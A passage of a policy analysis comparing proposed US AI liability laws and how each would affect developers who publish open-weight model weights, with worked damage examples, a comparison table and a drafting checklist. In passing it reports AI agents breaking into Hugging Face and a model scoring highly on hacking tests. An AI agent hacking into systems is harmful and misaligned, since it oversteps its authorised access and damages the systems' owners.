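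Under the bill, deployers who substantially modify a system are also liable as developers, but a change counts as substantial only if the original developer did not authorise or reasonably anticipate it. Since developers know that people remove safeguards, someone who removes them and republishes the model could argue that the change was predictable and therefore not substantial. The original developer could still be liable, because the bill excuses it from liability for defects only when a substantial modification was the sole cause of the harm.

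Other deployers, such as a company that runs the model for customers, can have a court dismiss them from the case if the developer is a party, is within the court's jurisdiction and can pay. This doesn't apply if they misused or substantially modified the system. If the developer is insolvent or out of reach, the deployer may have to pay what the developer would have owed. An American company that hosts a Chinese model could therefore be liable in place of the Chinese developer, which gives it a reason to prefer models from developers that American courts can reach. The rule would have little effect on criminals who run downloaded models themselves.

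The U.S. Senate bill *S. 2937* (2025) went to the Judiciary Committee on September 29, 2025. It would apply to any lawsuit filed after enactment, even if the harm or conduct came earlier. Developers would therefore face new liability for weights they have already released and can no longer improve or recall. This liability would compensate victims but could not make those releases safer.

Supporters of the AI LEAD Act disagree about how much guidance it gives. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, an executive at the AI company Bria praises the prospect of clear standards for responsible development. But the sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, notes that the bill does not prescribe particular steps. An open-weight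 developer would have to guess what a court would consider careful. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy.

Hawley's newer bill concerns hacking by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. He first described it as making AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He and Senator Chris Murphy had introduced the bill by October 1, Graham reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026).

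The AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the main federal hacking law. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and did not use reasonable safeguards (葉, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, 2026). This standard is closer to negligence than to recklessness, which usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. The bill keeps a stricter test for operators, who would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage.

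The AI Agent Accountability Act would give open-weight developers a strong reason to test for hacking skills and remove related training material. Moonshot could cite its removal of such material from Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model's 81% score would show that the company knew the model could hack. Criminal penalties could influence even a developer with few assets, because its executives could still go to prison. But a developer that published only weights might argue that the agent's developer was whoever connected the model to tools and gave it instructions.

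Senate negotiators are also drafting a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models, as Stan reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Companies would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe releases, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, who lead the talks, had not published the bill's text by September 14.

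The draft would also override state AI laws. If that included state negligence law and Congress gave victims no federal claim, developers could face a stricter duty but pay less in damages. The power to block a release might matter more for open weights than the duty or the damages, because no later order can recall them. The effect could be small at first because the best open-weight models are some months behind the models most likely to be covered. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they help defenders, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the opposite is more likely.

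An earlier discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), the draft would override some state AI rules but let states adopt stronger protections. A developer could therefore still face different standards in different states.

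The main argument for holding developers liable only for carelessness is that a careful developer can publish a valuable model without paying for every crime committed with it. But this works only if courts know what care requires and victims can prove what went wrong inside a company.

### Charging developers however careful they were

On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, Wu reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc.

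Trahan's draft CLAIM Act is aimed at harm caused by developers' agents, such as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. If it also covered crimes people commit with downloaded models, its effect on release would depend on how it divided the loss between the misuser and the developer. In the example, the developer would publish the model with moderate precautions if it owed only its own share, but would withhold it if it owed everything the misuser could not pay.

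The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model bill, a text that campaigners offer to legislatures. It covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train an AI model. It would make them strictly liable when their models cause at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The $100 million harm in the example would qualify only if it met one of the other conditions, such as by shutting down a power grid.

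Under the ARCH Act, a developer that releases weights would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm that occurs within five years of release, including harm from models derived from those weights. Someone who removed the safeguards with little computing power would not be liable under the bill, though other laws would still apply to them and to the misuser. Developers in the chain of derived models would be jointly and severally liable and could seek contribution from each other. A developer could not avoid liability by publishing through a subsidiary with no money, because the bill also covers the companies that manage the subsidiary.

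Another clause in the ARCH Act makes developers strictly liable for all catastrophic harm caused by their models, with no time limit and no requirement that the harm be foreseeable. If the five-year clause is an exception to that rule, publishing weights would carry less liability than hosting the same model. If it is an additional ground for liability, the time limit would protect the developer much less. The five-year clause also uses the term "high-capability AI model", which the bill never defines.

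Suppose the possible harm is $1 billion, and the developer spends $1.1 million on precautions and gains $2 million from publishing. It would release the weights only if the remaining chance of catastrophe were below about 0.09%. A developer that could lose only $100 million would accept a chance ten times as high. The ARCH Act would therefore discourage large companies most, unless it also required smaller ones to have insurance.

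The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) compares frontier AI with blasting and argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside a laboratory. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call. Strict liability discourages the release of models that no safeguard would make safe, but it can also keep valuable models private, as in the release example. Restricting it to catastrophes reduces this problem, because developers would not be strictly liable when someone uses their models for ordinary fraud.

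The Future of Life Institute's second model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would require a victim to show that the model was defective. Any developer, distributor or deployer that helped cause the harm could then owe all of it. The institute emphasises in its summary that each party's share would reflect its contribution (Future of Life Institute, 2026), but if the damages were $100 million and the misuser had only $1 million, the developer would still pay the other $99 million.

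Under the Frontier AI Product Liability Act, a developer could avoid liability by proving that an unforeseeable alteration caused the harm. This defense would not cover routine fine-tuning or changes that the developer should have known its release would enable, so it would rarely apply when safeguards were removed. Courts would consider whether the safeguards were reasonably robust against fine-tuning and whether the developer had tested whether they could be removed. Courts could also draw conclusions against a developer that failed to keep its test records for six years, which would make skipping tests riskier.

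Other tests for a defect are harder for open-weight models to pass. Courts would also consider whether people could monitor, update and stop the model, and no developer can do this for copies on other people's computers. If courts relied heavily on these factors, they might treat every open-weight release as defective. The bill also covers companies that host models for download, so a website such as Hugging Face might remove weights that their developer was willing to publish.

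### Protecting developers that meet conditions

Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would protect developers from many claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI to serve their clients, if the developer publishes documentation about the model. It would not protect developers that acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct, according to NBC News. The bill would do little to change developers' liability for crimes such as cyberattacks, because its protection applies to professionals' use of AI for clients.

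Disclosure would be a weak condition for protecting developers from liability for misuse. If the RISE Act's protection were extended to misuse and the required documents cost $50,000 to prepare, the developer in the example would publish them with the weights and take no other precautions. Society's net gain would be $5.95 million, slightly less than if only the misuser were liable. The gain could be larger if outside researchers used the documents to find and fix problems before anyone exploited them.

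Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, proposed stronger conditions in his 2025 paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The government would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers that chose to join. A certified developer would not owe damages when other people misused its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. A private body could withdraw a developer's protection, and the government could revoke the licence of a body that ignored violations.

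If certification required heavy precautions, the developer in the example would spend $1.1 million and publish, and society would gain $7.4 million. That matches the best result under negligence, but under certification the developer would know the standard before release. But if certification required companies to monitor users, no open-weight developer could qualify. Developers could also choose the most lenient certifier, so the plan depends heavily on the government's willingness to revoke licences.

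Ball also drafted a statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025). It proposes transparency rules and a three-year national learning period to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, while strengthening judge-made law to hold developers accountable. Unlike the certification plan, it would leave misuse claims to the courts.

Some states have proposed safe harbors for companies that follow risk management practices such as NIST's, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*. These proposals could reduce legal uncertainty, but a company can document a careful process and still release weights that are easy to misuse. A useful safe harbor for open weights would require testing the model after someone has tried to remove its safeguards.

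### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Standard for the developer | Who bears what the misuser cannot pay | Altered models | Status | Likely effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal policy framework | No liability for others' misuse | Victims | Original developer protected | Recommendation | More publication, fewer precautions |
| SB 1047 | Reasonable care | Left to other law | Modifier responsible above both thresholds | Vetoed in 2024 | More testing, some delays |
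| AI LEAD Act | Reasonable care, plus strict liability for defects | Developer or victims, depending on "portion" | Modifier liable for unanticipated major changes | Sent to committee in 2025 | More care, possibly less publication |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Reasonable safeguards against hacking | Unclear | Unclear | Introduced in 2026 | More testing and filtering |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Design to prevent catastrophe | Unclear | Unclear | Under negotiation in September 2026 | Government could block some releases |
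| CLAIM Act | Liability despite reasonable care | Unclear | Unclear | Discussion draft | Less publication if it covers misuse |
| ARCH Act | Strict liability for catastrophe | Developer | Developer liable for derivatives | Model bill | Large developers withhold risky models |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Liability for a defective model | Developer | Developer liable unless change was unforeseeable | Model bill | More care, some hosts may withdraw |
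| RISE Act | Disclosure | Not aimed at crime | Not aimed at crime | Introduced in 2025 | Little |
| Ball's certification plan | Certified standards | Victims, if developer is certified | Depends on the certifier | Proposal | Depends on the certifier |

### Damage caps and compulsory insurance

A legislature could add a damage cap or an insurance requirement to any rule that makes developers pay. In the example, strict joint and several liability leads the developer to withhold a valuable model. With damages capped at $50 million, the developer would publish the model with moderate precautions, and society would gain $7.2 million instead of nothing. But if a crime then occurred, victims would go without $49 million in compensation. A $15 million cap would be too low to make any precautions worthwhile for the developer.

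A cap can also lead a developer to release a model that does society more harm than good. If the model were worth only $2.2 million to society, the developer would still publish it under the $50 million cap, and society would lose $0.6 million. Lawmakers would have to set a cap without knowing the benefits of future models.

Compulsory insurance gives developers with too little money to fear a lawsuit a reason to take precautions. In the earlier example, a company with $5 million published without precautions even under a negligence rule. Suppose the law required it to carry $100 million of cover, and an insurer checked its precautions and charged a premium equal to the expected damages. Under joint and several liability, the company would pay $3.96 million in premiums if it published without precautions. Heavy precautions would cost $1.1 million and eliminate the expected damages, so the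 company would take them and publish the model.

Under strict liability, the same company would pay about $2.6 million for heavy precautions and insurance together, so it would withhold the model. An insurance requirement therefore does not correct a rule that already discourages publication too much. The requirement could also become a ban if insurers refused to cover AI, which some standard policies now exclude.

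American law combines liability caps and insurance for nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act, reactor operators buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a large accident, and the law limits their liability beyond that. This system would be harder to copy for AI, because regulators know where every reactor is but cannot easily stop an uninsured developer from uploading a model's weights.

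### A drafting checklist

1. The misuser's share: State whether juries should compare a deliberate crime with a careless release, and whether the developer owes its own percentage or the whole loss. Avoid phrases such as the AI LEAD Act's "portion of harm", which could mean $30 million or $99 million for the same crime.

2. Insolvency: Decide who pays when the misuser, the modifier or the developer has no money. If the developer must cover the misuser's share, consider requiring insurance and making parent companies liable, so that a subsidiary with few assets cannot publish without fear of damages.

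3. Alteration: Judge a change by the danger it adds as well as by its cost. Make the modifier responsible for new dangers, but specify when the original developer remains responsible for abilities that were already in the model. Include people who remove safeguards and republish a model, even if the original developer could have predicted it.

4. Standard of care: Judge the developer on what it could do before release, including testing the model against someone trying to remove its safeguards. Say whether publication itself can be careless, and give no credit for safeguards that do not last. Make it costlier to skip a test than to report a bad result.

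5. Duration: Set an end date and say whether it applies to every claim. If the chance of a $100 million harm were 0.5% a year, five years of joint and several liability would cost the developer about $2.5 million in expected damages, and ten years about $5 million. A short period makes publication easier but leaves later victims without a claim.

6. Foreign developers: Require an agent who can receive a lawsuit, as the AI LEAD Act does, but also consider whether a victim could collect any money. The AI LEAD Act bars foreign developers that name no agent from deploying in the United States, which could deter businesses from using their models but would not remove copies that criminals already have. If local hosts must pay instead, limit that duty to copies they run or distribute, so that they do not owe damages for a download they had nothing to do with.
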